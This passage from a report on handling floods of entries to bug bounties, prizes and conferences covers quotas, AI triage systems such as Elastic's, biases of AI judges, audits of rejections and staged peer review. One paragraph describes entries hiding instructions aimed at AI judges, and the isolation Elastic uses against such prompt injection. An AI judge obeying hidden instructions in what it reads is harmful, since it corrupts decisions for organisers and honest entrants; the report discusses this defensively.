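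Drawing lots is more useful after some sorting. Some research funders draw lots among proposals that reviewers have rated about equally, where further debate would mostly make the ranking more random. If too many entries pass an objective check, prize organizers could likewise draw lots among them.

The organiser should draw people at random, not entries, or each extra entry will improve a person's chance of being drawn. People could still cheat by opening extra accounts, so a draw needs identity checks even more than a quota does. A draw is also legally risky in a contest that charges for entry.

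### Apple's limit and the macOS flaw

In June 2026, Apple's bounty program capped how many reports each person could have open and added a 30-day wait for anyone who reached the cap, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Such a cap can also restrict good researchers, but Apple let researchers ask for a higher limit.

Bynario, a seven-person Italian security startup, sent Apple eight reports in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. It reached Apple's submission limit after sending five reports that year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). One of the findings it couldn't report was a flaw in Screen Sharing that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. HotHardware put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000.

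The limit delayed the report but didn't prevent a fix. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-43760. According to the timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, Bynario and others reported that flaw before 27 July, when Apple released the macOS version that fixed it. The limit began in June, so it can't have delayed the report by more than about eight weeks.

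Apple rewards only the first complete report of a flaw, so a researcher who has to wait even 30 days may lose the payment to a rival who reports the same flaw in the meantime. That gives the researcher more reason to publish the flaw or sell it elsewhere.

A quota is meant to make people send their best findings first, but that is difficult when findings turn up one at a time. In Lawford's example, an author who sees all ten manuscripts at once submits two with an average value of 0.86. If the manuscripts arrive one by one and the author must decide on each immediately, the best strategy averages 0.82, and submitting the first two averages 0.50. A researcher racing rivals to report each flaw is closer to submitting the first two, and may have used up the quota before finding a serious flaw.

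A limit on open reports also means that researchers can submit new reports only as fast as the company closes their earlier ones, so a slower company blocks more good reports. If Apple allowed five open reports and took 60 days to close each one, Bynario could send 30 a year and would need about 20 months to report 50 flaws.

Bounties can reduce this harm by letting researchers replace a waiting report with a more serious one, or by exempting reports from the limit if a machine has confirmed their proof. Apple lets researchers ask for more slots, which also helps, but someone has to read the requests, and AI can write those too.

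## Using AI judges for triage

Fees and quotas reduce the number of entries, but somebody still has to sort those that remain. An AI judge can read them all for a dollar or two per entry. The main risk is that it rejects good entries and nobody notices.

### Elastic's triage system

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) is the fullest public account of such a system. Elastic makes software for searching and monitoring data, and runs its bounty through HackerOne. It received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so handling them all by hand would take about 700 to 1,400 hours.

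HackerOne's own AI sorts the reports first, and Elastic's system processes only the ones it forwards. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude model then works through eight stages:

1. Summarise what the reporter claims.
2. Decide whether the behaviour is a security flaw or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. Work out who could realistically exploit it.
4. Check that the bounty covers the product and version.
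5. Score the severity.
6. Decide whether an automatic test could reproduce the flaw.
7. Recommend reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting the report or asking for more information.
8. Look back over the analysis for bias and inconsistency.

Elastic considers the third stage the most important. In this stage, the agent has to work out what access an attacker would need and whether someone with that access could already do the same damage by ordinary means. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of the system repeated the reporter's description without checking it.

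The agent also follows rules about Elastic's products. For example, exposing source code is not a flaw if the code is already public. Other rules give the share of past reports that Elastic accepted in each category, and the agent requires more evidence in categories with low rates. Adding these rates improved accuracy more than any other change. The drawback is that a valid report of an unusual kind now needs more evidence.

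A second Claude agent assesses the report before reading the first analysis. It can then agree, correct details or disagree. If it disagrees, the report goes straight to an engineer. In tests, this review caught problems in roughly 15% of cases.

If the analysis recommends it, the system sets up the product on a separate temporary machine and follows the reporter's steps there. This confirms the flaw about half the time. The analysis rejects roughly 70% of reports before this step.

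The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report and an attempt at reproduction costs $0.80 to $4.90, so a typical report comes to about $2. An engineer at $100 an hour would cost $50 to $100 per report. The saving is smaller than that difference, because an engineer still makes the final decision on every report that reaches the system. If that takes ten minutes, 1,000 reports still need 167 hours of an engineer's time.

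### What calibration revealed

Elastic tuned the system by comparing its recommendations on past reports with analysts' decisions. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of corrections raised accuracy, the share of reports on which the system matched the analysts, from 75% to 84%. Precision, the share of the reports it accepted that analysts had also accepted, rose from 52% to 68%, so even after tuning, analysts had rejected about a third of the reports the system accepted.

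Neither figure gives the share of valid reports that the system rejects, which also depends on how many of the 300 reports were valid. Elastic does not state that number. If each report counts as either valid or invalid, every row of the table is consistent with 84% accuracy and 68% precision.

| Valid reports in the sample | Valid reports accepted | Valid reports rejected | Bad reports accepted |
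|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| 75 | 51 | 24 | 24 |
| 90 | 79 | 11 | 37 |

The system might therefore be losing 12% of valid reports or 62% of them.

Elastic then ran the system on its full history of 3,317 reports and found failures that had not shown up in the sample. The system accepted too many reports of injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input. It rejected too many valid reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in other people's browsers. Reports about access control were the hardest to judge.

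A sample of 300 is too small to show such patterns reliably. If it covers 15 categories equally, each has 20 reports, and a judge that is right 80% of the time could easily score from 60% to 95% on those. Elastic responded by adding examples from past reports and adjusting the thresholds for each category. It also had to reorganise its rules, because the model gave less weight to old rules whenever new ones were added.

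### What agreement with past verdicts can show

Elastic's main result is that its system matched human verdicts on 85% of 764 past reports. That figure alone doesn't show that the system can identify valid reports. If 15% of reports are valid, as at curl, a program that rejects everything would also match 85% of the verdicts. Elastic's system clearly does better than such a program, since it accepts many reports and is usually right when it does.

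Past verdicts also contain mistakes, so a system compared against them gets credit for repeating a mistake and is marked wrong for correcting one. Suppose the analysts were right 90% of the time. A system that agreed with them on 85% of reports could be right anywhere from 75% of the time, if it repeated all their mistakes, to 95%, if it corrected them all.

New reports may also differ from the 3,317 old ones, most of which date from before 2026, when fewer reporters used AI. Elastic used its whole history of reports to tune the system and does not say that it kept the 764 test reports out of the tuning, so the system may do worse on reports it has never seen. By August 2026 it had been running on live reports for several weeks, but Elastic had not yet published its accuracy on them.

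People agree less often when judging research. Two NeurIPS committees gave the same verdict on 77% of papers. An AI judge that matched one of them on 85% of papers would be reproducing some of that committee's chance decisions.

Nitu argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined set of reports, known answers, measured errors and a denominator. An organiser who buys triage should ask for the false rejection rate separately.

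### How much the AI may decide alone

Nitu built a triage system at Splunk, another software company. Splunk lets its AI do slightly more than Elastic does, and two bounty platforms let theirs do much more. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) describes HackerOne's practice, and *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) covers HackenProof, which runs bounties for cryptocurrency projects.

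| Organisation | What the AI does without a person | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Posts its analysis as an internal comment | The verdict on every report that reaches the system |
| Splunk | Posts a verdict on an internal ticket if the evidence is complete | Rewards, replies to reporters and any change to the verdict |
| HackerOne | Closes clear spam, duplicates and reports that need no action | Complex reports, and closed ones that a researcher contests |
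| HackenProof | Triages 70% of reports | The other 30% |

Splunk's system has a useful safeguard against false rejections. The AI needs positive proof, such as a root cause shared with an earlier report, to call a report a duplicate or a false positive. Without that proof, the case stays open for a person to review.

HackerOne's agents now process close to half of all reports. Lee says the company extended automatic closing gradually, after the agents had proved more accurate than its baseline, and that they match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts. He gives no error rate. In October 2026, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, despite record volume in the previous quarter. It had also added analysts and required identity checks for bounties, so the agents may be only part of the reason.

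HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, and its AI handled 70% of them alone, or roughly 4,300 a month. The company wants to raise that share to 85% by the end of the year. If 1% of the AI's verdicts are wrong, it already makes 43 mistakes a month. The company's sales page, *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services*, recommends a more cautious option to most clients, in which analysts confirm every decision.

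An AI that can close reports but not approve payments can't be tricked into paying anyone. At worst, a manipulated report reaches a human analyst. But every mistake the AI makes without human review is a false rejection, the error that Bugcrowd's designers most wanted to avoid.

False rejections are also the hardest mistakes to notice. A judge who wastes an hour on a bad entry will complain, but no judge sees the good entries that the AI rejects. An organiser who adjusts the filter after each complaint will therefore keep making it stricter.

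Some uses of AI carry less of this risk. Ng reports that Immunefi, a rival of HackenProof, has a tool that can flag a duplicate report before the researcher submits it. The researcher can then drop it or explain why it is new.

### AI reviewers at two conferences

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. The system could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid.

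The AI reviews were clearly labeled and gave no scores or recommendations. Each paper also had at least two human reviewers, so AAAI tested AI as a supplement to human review rather than as a filter.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues, and in written comments they most often complained of poor judgment of novelty and significance. Of the committee members who answered, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

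Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 versions of published papers, each with one planted flaw. It found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on flaws in the paper's claimed significance (45%). The test did not measure false alarms, so it can't show how many sound papers an organiser would lose by rejecting every paper in which the AI reports a serious error.

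AI reviews can also help before anyone submits. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) summarises trials at STOC and ICML that gave authors AI feedback on their drafts. In these trials, 35% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. A prize organiser could offer a similar check before the deadline, although it would also teach entrants what an AI judge looks for.

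Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, let AI judges reject papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 papers and removed 62 incomplete ones. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

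The three models had identical instructions but gave different scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.2, so a fixed pass mark of 4 would have been harder to reach with some models than with others. On the 79 papers that experts read, GPT-5's and Claude's scores differed from the expert's by about one point on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their best results.

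The AI judges spared the experts from reading 174 papers. But no expert assessed those papers, so Bianchi and colleagues can't say how many good ones the conference lost. An automatic check of references was easier to trust, because a person can verify each finding in a minute. It found 142 papers with at least one reference that it could not match to a real publication.

### How deep a cut AI scores can support

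ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so researchers can test an AI judge against real decisions. Georgantas (2026) did this in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* with a reviewing tool he develops. He fixed his hypotheses in advance and scored 300 papers submitted for 2026, including 150 that ICLR rejected, 100 it accepted as posters and 50 it chose for talks. The tool scored a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time.

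He presents the tool only as a way to flag weak papers for a second look. The table, calculated from his results, shows what would happen if an organiser rejected the lowest-scoring papers outright.

| Papers cut, lowest scores first | Share of ICLR's rejects removed | Share of ICLR's talks removed |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 35% | 4% |
| 111 | 62% | 8% |
| 167 | 79% | 26% |

A light cut does little harm, but a deep one removes a quarter of the papers that ICLR rated most highly. ICLR may have overrated some of these, since two committees at NeurIPS agreed little on such papers. Still, if a prize's judges had time to read only 200 of 5,000 entries, triage would have to cut 96%, far more than these results can justify.

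Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, got worse results. In a simulation with 60 ICLR papers, AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores, but at 0.49 with each other. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for one model and 6.1 for another, against 4.3 for people. Among 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review at ICLR, the average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. This test favored the human scores, since committees rely on them to make decisions.

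The choice of papers may explain part of the difference between the two studies. One in six of Georgantas's papers had been accepted as a talk, a far higher share than at the real conference, and very good papers are easier to tell from rejects. An organiser should therefore test an AI judge on a realistic mix of entries, including many near the cutoff.

### Bias towards machine-written text

AI judges tend to give higher scores to AI-written text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, took 100 ICLR papers by people and had an AI write papers on the same topics. The AI predicted its results instead of running experiments. An AI judge accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. People then compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in the AI papers' favour, and preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%.

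Style accounts for part of this. When an AI polished 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the pass mark of 6. One model family both wrote and judged the papers in the main experiment, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern with judges from three other families.

The AI judge also gave lower scores to human papers with more negative words in their abstracts. These papers were often about bias, risks, attacks or limitations. About 5% of the human papers still failed after five rounds of revision, although ICLR's reviewers had given them middling scores and one had been accepted. Lower scores for negative abstracts would matter a great deal in a prize for AI alignment research, where many entries are about risks and failures.

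*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI judges accepted up to 82% of papers with invented results. Some of the judges raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. A person should review any entry that draws such a warning, because a good overall score can otherwise hide the warning.

Names can bias AI judges as well. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which AI judges favoured work from elite institutions and well-known authors. Removing names and affiliations before judging is an easy precaution.

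It is harder to hide which model wrote an entry. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. In all four families, answers did better with a judge from their own family than with the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, which was associated with much of the effect.

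Some earlier studies exaggerated this kind of bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured preference to judges being unsure which answer was right. Later work still detects the smaller bias that remains. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the model's name does little to reduce it.

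Awuni and colleagues found that the judge picked a different winner in 55% of comparisons when they swapped the order of the two answers. This problem is larger but easier to deal with. An organiser who uses AI to compare entries should run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie.

The models in that study are fairly old, and current ones may be less sensitive to order. Each organiser has to measure the effect of order again with the judge it plans to use.

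### Why several AI judges may count as one

A panel of AI judges can help only if its members make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

If *n* judges are equally accurate and every pair of them has error correlation *r*, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging

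*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent judges, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar calculation for nine leading models from seven families, which came to about two independent votes.

Sources disagree about whether mixing AI judges from different providers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looks at AI judges and finds about as much correlation between providers as within one. Better models may not solve the problem either, since the 2025 study found that more accurate models shared more errors.

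A unanimous rejection by AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 10% of good entries. All three would reject 1 in 1,000 good entries if their errors were independent, but 1 in 10 if they shared every error.

Elastic's second agent reads the report afresh and has different instructions, but it runs on Claude like the first. If Claude misunderstands a certain kind of flaw, the second agent will probably repeat the first agent's mistake instead of catching it.

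### Entries written for the judge

Someone with access to a model similar to the AI judge can score drafts privately and submit the one that scores highest. Baumann and colleagues found that a single AI rewrite that left the science unchanged raised a paper's AI scores by 0.45 points on average. The rewritten papers also became more alike. Conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing, which includes rewrites like these.

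Keeping the judge's instructions secret offers limited protection. Georgantas compared his tool, whose instructions run to several thousand words, with a one-paragraph prompt on the same model. The short prompt sorted 100 papers almost as well. An entrant can therefore build a rough copy of a judge without seeing its instructions.

Revising an entry to please an AI judge can improve it. Li and colleagues had people check revisions that an AI made in response to AI reviews, and the checkers found improvements in 81 of the 174 problems that editing could fix. The organiser wants entrants to correct real mistakes but gains nothing from improvements in style. The organiser can base rejections on specific faults that a person can verify, such as code that doesn't run or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, and can withhold the scores so that entrants can't use the real judge for practice.

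An entry may also contain instructions to the AI judge that are hidden from human readers. The organisers of Agents4Science scanned for such text, found two papers that tried to manipulate the judges, and accepted neither. Most conferences ban the practice. A scan won't catch every attempt, so the organiser should also limit what a deceived judge could do.

Elastic treats this as the most likely attack on its system. Its agents can't send messages, approve rewards or use the company's HackerOne account. They write their results to storage, and a separate program posts them as an internal comment for an engineer to read. The agent that analyses a report never runs the reporter's code. By the same principle, an AI judge in a prize should have no access to other entries, entrants' details or the payment system, and a person should read any entry before it wins.

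### Auditing the rejects

To estimate how many good entries an AI judge has rejected, experts have to read some of the rejects. Suppose it rejects 4,000 of 5,000 entries, and experts read 300 of the rejects, chosen at random. If 1% of the rejects were good, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none among the 300. Finding none therefore suggests that at most about 1% of the rejects are good, but that could still be 40 entries.

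| Good entries found among 300 rejects | Best estimate for all 4,000 | Plausible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 13 | 63 |
| 3 | 40 | 103 |

The experts only have to decide whether each rejected entry deserved a full reading. If that takes 15 minutes per entry, they can check 300 entries in 75 hours. Full readings at two hours each would take 600 hours, more than the ten-judge panel in the earlier example has for the whole prize.

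It helps if the auditors don't know which entries the AI rejected. The organiser can mix the sample with entries that passed and hide the AI's comments. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that a random 5% of the papers rejected by an AI gate should still go to the normal human judging, which would be about 300 papers at a conference the size of NeurIPS.

The organiser should finish the audit before announcing any rejections, and should state in the call what will happen if it goes badly. One possible rule is that if the audit finds two or more good entries among the 300, the organiser stops all automatic rejection until they have lowered the cutoff and run a new audit. If 1% of the rejects are good, the sample will trigger this rule about 80% of the time.

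Random audits can easily miss the AI's mistakes when good entries are rare. If 10 of the 4,000 rejects are good, there is a 46% chance that the sample will include none of them. And if the judges find 45 good entries among those that passed, an audit that finds none among the rejects can't rule out that the AI rejected another 40, nearly half of all the good entries.

Seeding gives a more precise answer. The organiser secretly adds entries that experts already know to be good and counts how many the AI rejects. If the organiser adds 30 and the AI passes them all, its false rejection rate is probably below 10%. If 45 good entries were among those that passed, the AI would then have wrongly rejected about five at most, instead of 40.

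This works only if the seeds resemble the good entries that real entrants send. Unpublished work or strong entries from earlier rounds are better than famous papers, which are unsuitable because the model may recognise them. The set should include types that AI judges tend to underrate, such as plainly written papers, negative results and work about risks. The organiser must remove the seeds before choosing winners. The organiser can measure false acceptances in the same way, using seeds with a planted error, like the altered papers in AAAI's test.

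Entrants can catch some mistaken rejections if they are allowed to appeal. At HackerOne, a researcher who comments on an automatically closed report gets a human review at no charge. In a large prize, agents could appeal every rejection, so a deposit makes more sense. Suppose the deposit is $50, the cost of a half-hour human reading, and the entrant loses it unless the reader overturns the rejection. If reinstatement is worth $2,000 to the entrant, an appeal pays off on average when its chance of success is above 2.4%. If reinstatement is worth $20, the chance has to be above 71%.

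To judge those chances, entrants need to know the specific reason for the rejection. Some good entrants will still give up, particularly newcomers who assume the verdict is right, and a few won't be able to afford the deposit. Successful appeals therefore show only some of the AI's mistakes, and the organiser still needs the random audit to estimate the rest.

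## Spending human judgment in stages

Fees, quotas and AI triage may still leave more entries than people can read in full. Judges can then look briefly at every entry and save full readings for those that could still change the result. If a quick look takes six minutes and a full reading takes two hours, reading 1,000 entries in full takes 2,000 hours. Looking quickly at all of them and then reading the best 100 in full takes 300 hours.

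The Commonwealth Short Story Prize worked roughly this way, with a team of readers and then a panel of judges. A good entry rejected after a quick look never gets a second look, so the early rounds have to be accurate as well as quick.

### The staged funnel

Arbuzov and colleagues, whose simulations found little benefit in limiting who may submit, propose changing how a conference judges papers instead. For every 1,000 papers, their design has three stages:

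| Stage | Papers in | Papers out | Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gate | 1,000 | 800 | An AI reads each paper | 0 |
| Sorting summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 sorts of ten summaries, one hour each | 1,600 |
| Full reviews | 300 | 245 | 900 reviews, two hours each | 1,800 |

The total is 3,400 hours, or 3.4 per paper, compared with 6 when every paper gets three full reviews.

The AI gate turns back papers that are badly written or make basic errors of reasoning, but it doesn't judge their ideas. An AI also drafts a short summary of each paper, called a gist, which covers the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. Authors spend about half an hour correcting each gist. The total leaves out this time, which comes to 400 to 500 hours.

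Each submission names one of its authors as a reader, who must do an average of 1.6 sorts and 0.9 full reviews. In a sort, the reader ranks ten randomly chosen gists from best to worst. Twenty readers sort each gist, and its average position determines whether the paper becomes a finalist. Three readers then read each finalist in full and check that it fulfills the claims in its gist. The final ranking combines the sorts with the full reviews.

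Readers sort gists rather than score them because scoring takes longer. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that scoring a gist takes 15 minutes and placing it among ten takes six, so in two hours a reader can score eight gists or place twenty. Sorting also cancels out differences in how harsh readers are, since even a harsh reader has to put one of the ten gists first.

In the simulation, the funnel accepts 95.5% of papers that truly rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system. It accepts 0.3% of papers from the bottom half, compared with 5%. A prize with few awards is more like the conference's selection of about four papers in every 1,000 for its most prestigious talks. If new readers repeated the funnel process, they would choose only 39% of the same papers for those talks, though that is up from 3% under the current system.

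### What the simulation assumes

Arbuzov and colleagues fitted their model to the reviewer disagreement measured in the two NeurIPS experiments. Nobody has measured how well people sort gists, how well readers drawn from the submissions judge papers, or how accurate the AI gate would be. In the model, all three have the same error as one full review.

Most of the gain depends on the assumption that a six-minute look is as accurate as a two-hour reading. If it is, twenty looks leave an average error of about 0.35, on a scale where the spread in true quality is 1, compared with about 0.90 for three full reviews. People probably lose some accuracy by reading a summary instead of the paper, but the funnel can tolerate some loss. With three times the assumed error variance in the sorts, it still accepts 85.8% of papers between the top 3% and the top 10%. If every reader's judgments, including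 full reviews, have six times the assumed error variance, that figure falls to 74%, the same as now.

Shared errors would shrink the gain. When Arbuzov and colleagues treated part of the measured error as shared by all readers, the funnel accepted 81.5% of those papers. They also considered a design that takes only 2.0 hours per paper. It matches the current system's accuracy at the acceptance line if the assumptions hold, but is less accurate if readers have twice the assumed error variance. An organiser should therefore spend some of the saved time on extra readings.

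The simulation contains none of the low-effort papers that a flood brings, and nobody in it tries to cheat. The AI gate is supposed to stop such papers, but nobody has tested this kind of gate against them.

Rejected authors lose most of their feedback. Of every 1,000 papers, 700 get no written review from a person, whereas now each gets three. Authors whose papers are stopped at the gate receive the AI's report, and those whose papers are stopped at the sorting stage also learn their gist's average position. Authors may resent this. In 2020, NeurIPS area chairs skimmed papers and rejected 11% without full review, and the conference dropped the practice the next year after negative feedback.

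Arbuzov and colleagues describe other organisations that have tried parts of the design. In 2021 AAAI gave 7,133 papers two reviews each and rejected the 2,615 that got two confident recommendations to reject. A natural experiment suggested that only 2.9% of the rejected papers, or about 76, would have been accepted after further review. But AAAI's first stage used full reviews, so this result doesn't show that people can judge summaries as safely. ASPLOS, a computer architecture conference, asked committee members to read two-page abstracts first. About 55% of papers advanced, and the chairs warned that a flawed paper can get through on a strong abstract.

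Staging may also save less work than expected. Two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation began asking for four-page preliminary proposals in 2012, and about 75% of these went no further. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in comparison programmes.

### Astronomers who rank one another's proposals

Staged judging can recruit its readers from the entrants, so that the number of readers grows with the number of entries. The ALMA observatory in Chile has done this since 2021 to decide who may use its radio telescopes. In 2019 it needed 158 panel members, who each read about 100 proposals. Now each team that submits a proposal names a member to rank ten others, and ten people rank each proposal. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal.

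Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared five rounds of this system, covering 8,086 proposals and 80,814 reviews, with the earlier panels. Broadly, much the same kinds of applicants and proposals ranked well under both. Reviewers disagreed a great deal, and 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank. But panel members had disagreed almost as much before they met. The typical spread in ranks was 2.63 places under the new system, compared with 2.59 in a simulation based on the panels' initial scores and 2.40 in one based on their scores after discussion.

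Two of the new reviewers who had read the same two proposals ranked them in the same order only 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging can still turn such weak judgments into a useful ranking. If errors are independent and normally distributed, two groups of ten reviewers with this level of agreement would produce average rankings that correlate at about 0.7. At NeurIPS, the correlation between two committees was 0.55 to 0.59.

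The same calculation gives ALMA's reviewers roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times the error variance assumed for Arbuzov and colleagues' funnel, which is an amount the funnel can tolerate. However, ALMA's reviewers read whole proposals that the observatory matched to their expertise, so people sorting gists from unfamiliar fields may do worse.

Other reviewers rated 10% of ALMA's written reviews as low quality. Reviews by students and senior researchers received similar ratings. A proposer who receives ten reviews therefore has about a 65% chance of getting at least one low-quality review. Carpenter and Corvillón caution that ALMA began hiding proposers' names when it changed the system, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. They did not study whether the proposals that ranked highest led to better science.

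### Entrants who judge rivals for a prize

ALMA approves many projects, so a proposer gains little by marking down a single rival. Entrants have more to gain from marking down the leading entries when a prize has only one winner.

The best test so far is 100&Change, the MacArthur Foundation's competition for a single $100 million grant. Judges in the first round had complained of spending time on hopeless proposals. In the second, which opened in 2019, five fellow applicants reviewed each of the 475 valid proposals before the experts did. According to Molyneaux, a vice president at Lever for Change, which runs such competitions for donors, this step eliminated only 22 proposals, three of them because the applicants had not finished their reviews, which left the experts with 453 to read.

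Applicants could have safely removed more proposals. Lever for Change's *Lessons from Our First Peer-to-Peer Review* reports that the applicants and the expert panel tended to put the same proposals in the top and bottom quarters. The organisers also looked for unfairly low scores and found no evidence of them. That is encouraging, but the applicants were organisations with reputations to protect, and a hostile score would rarely have changed the result. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, so a proposal with four scores of 80 and one of 0 would still have passed with an average of 64, before statistical adjustment. The applicants' ranking mattered more in the third round, because the MacArthur Foundation sent at most 500 proposals to the experts.

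The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott's Yield Giving Open Call used the method on a larger scale in 2023, with 6,353 applications by Lever for Change's count. Eligible applicants each assessed at least five others, and 454 outside evaluators then read the top 1,000, according to NonProfit PRO. Each of those 1,000 applications got five outside reviews, so evaluators read about 11 each on average. If all 6,353 had gotten five outside reviews, the average would have been about 70.

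Entrants may also share a bias. In a 2021 contest for online mathematics explainers, each entrant had to spend an hour comparing pairs of entries to be eligible for the final round. 3Blue1Brown's *SoME1 results* reports about 13,000 comparisons for just over 1,200 entries, so each entry appeared in about 22. The top 100 was fairly stable after 7,000 comparisons, which suggests that the ranking was not random. But some entrants thought the contest was only for videos and marked down everything else, so the organisers looked through many of the non-video entries themselves. Entrants judging a research prize may favour safe work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute.

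### Safeguards against rivals, friends and agents

Organisers usually start by assigning entries at random. If each of 5,000 entrants judges 20 entries, a judge has only a 0.4% chance of being assigned a particular friend's or rival's entry. The Breakthrough Junior Challenge's *Peer-to-Peer Review*, which decides the whole first round of a science and mathematics video contest, also adjusts the scores statistically. Adjustment can correct for a judge who gives everyone low scores, but not for one who gives low scores only to the strongest entries, so the contest overstates its protection when it presents the combination as making it impossible to game the system.

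A selection rule can remove the direct gain from marking rivals down. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) calls a rule impartial if the scores an entrant gives cannot affect that entrant's own chance of selection. Choosing the entries with the highest totals is not impartial. An organiser can make selection impartial by dividing entrants into two groups, having each group judge only the other, and taking a fixed number from each. This loses some accuracy, because the best entries rarely divide evenly between the groups. If the organiser takes ten from each half of a large field, about 1.8 of the best 20 entries miss out on average, even with perfect judging.

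Impartial rules don't prevent deals between friends in different groups, and they fail when one person controls accounts in both. In the earlier example of 300 single entrants and 20 bulk senders, the bulk senders would cast 93% of the judgments if every entry carried the right to judge. The organiser therefore needs to give judging rights to verified people, not entries. If each person could submit at most two entries, and each of the 320 people spent an hour sorting, every entry would get about nine readings.

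Even a verified person can leave the judging to an AI agent. The published experience comes from contests where people were expected to do the reading, so it provides little evidence about this case. If agents do most of the judging, the organiser in effect gets a panel of AI judges. With the error correlation of 0.77 mentioned earlier, twenty of them provide about as much information as 1.3 independent judges. The organiser could buy the same amount of AI judging directly and would at least know which model it was using.

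Planted entries of known quality can expose entrants who sort carelessly or dishonestly, although a good AI judge would pass that check too. It is more important to let entrants choose only the finalists and have outside experts choose the winner, because each of 20 finalists would gain a lot by marking down the other 19.

### How many finalists to invite

Some prizes choose finalists first and ask them to do most of the work afterwards. A smaller shortlist may encourage each finalist to work harder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Everyone Can Submit*, using entrants who differ in ability. The organiser sees everyone's ability, admits the best *m* and announces the ability of the best entrant not admitted. Each finalist decides how much work to do, knowing that abler people can do the same work more easily.

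For a large field, Liu and colleagues prove that a single prize gives the best top performance, and that its expected value is proportional to

*m*/(2*m* − 1).

The formula gives 2/3 for two finalists and approaches 1/2 as the shortlist grows. The top performance with two finalists is therefore a third higher than without a shortlist. The table applies the formula to a $100,000 prize and values the best entry at what it would cost the most able entrant to produce.

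| Finalists | Expected value of the best entry |
|---|---|
| 2 | $66,700 |
| 3 | $60,000 |
| 5 | $55,600 |
| 10 | $52,600 |
| No shortlist | $50,000 |

In a large field, the finalists are almost equally able, and competition pushes their combined work up to about $100,000 regardless of the number of finalists. With more finalists, more of that work goes into losing entries.

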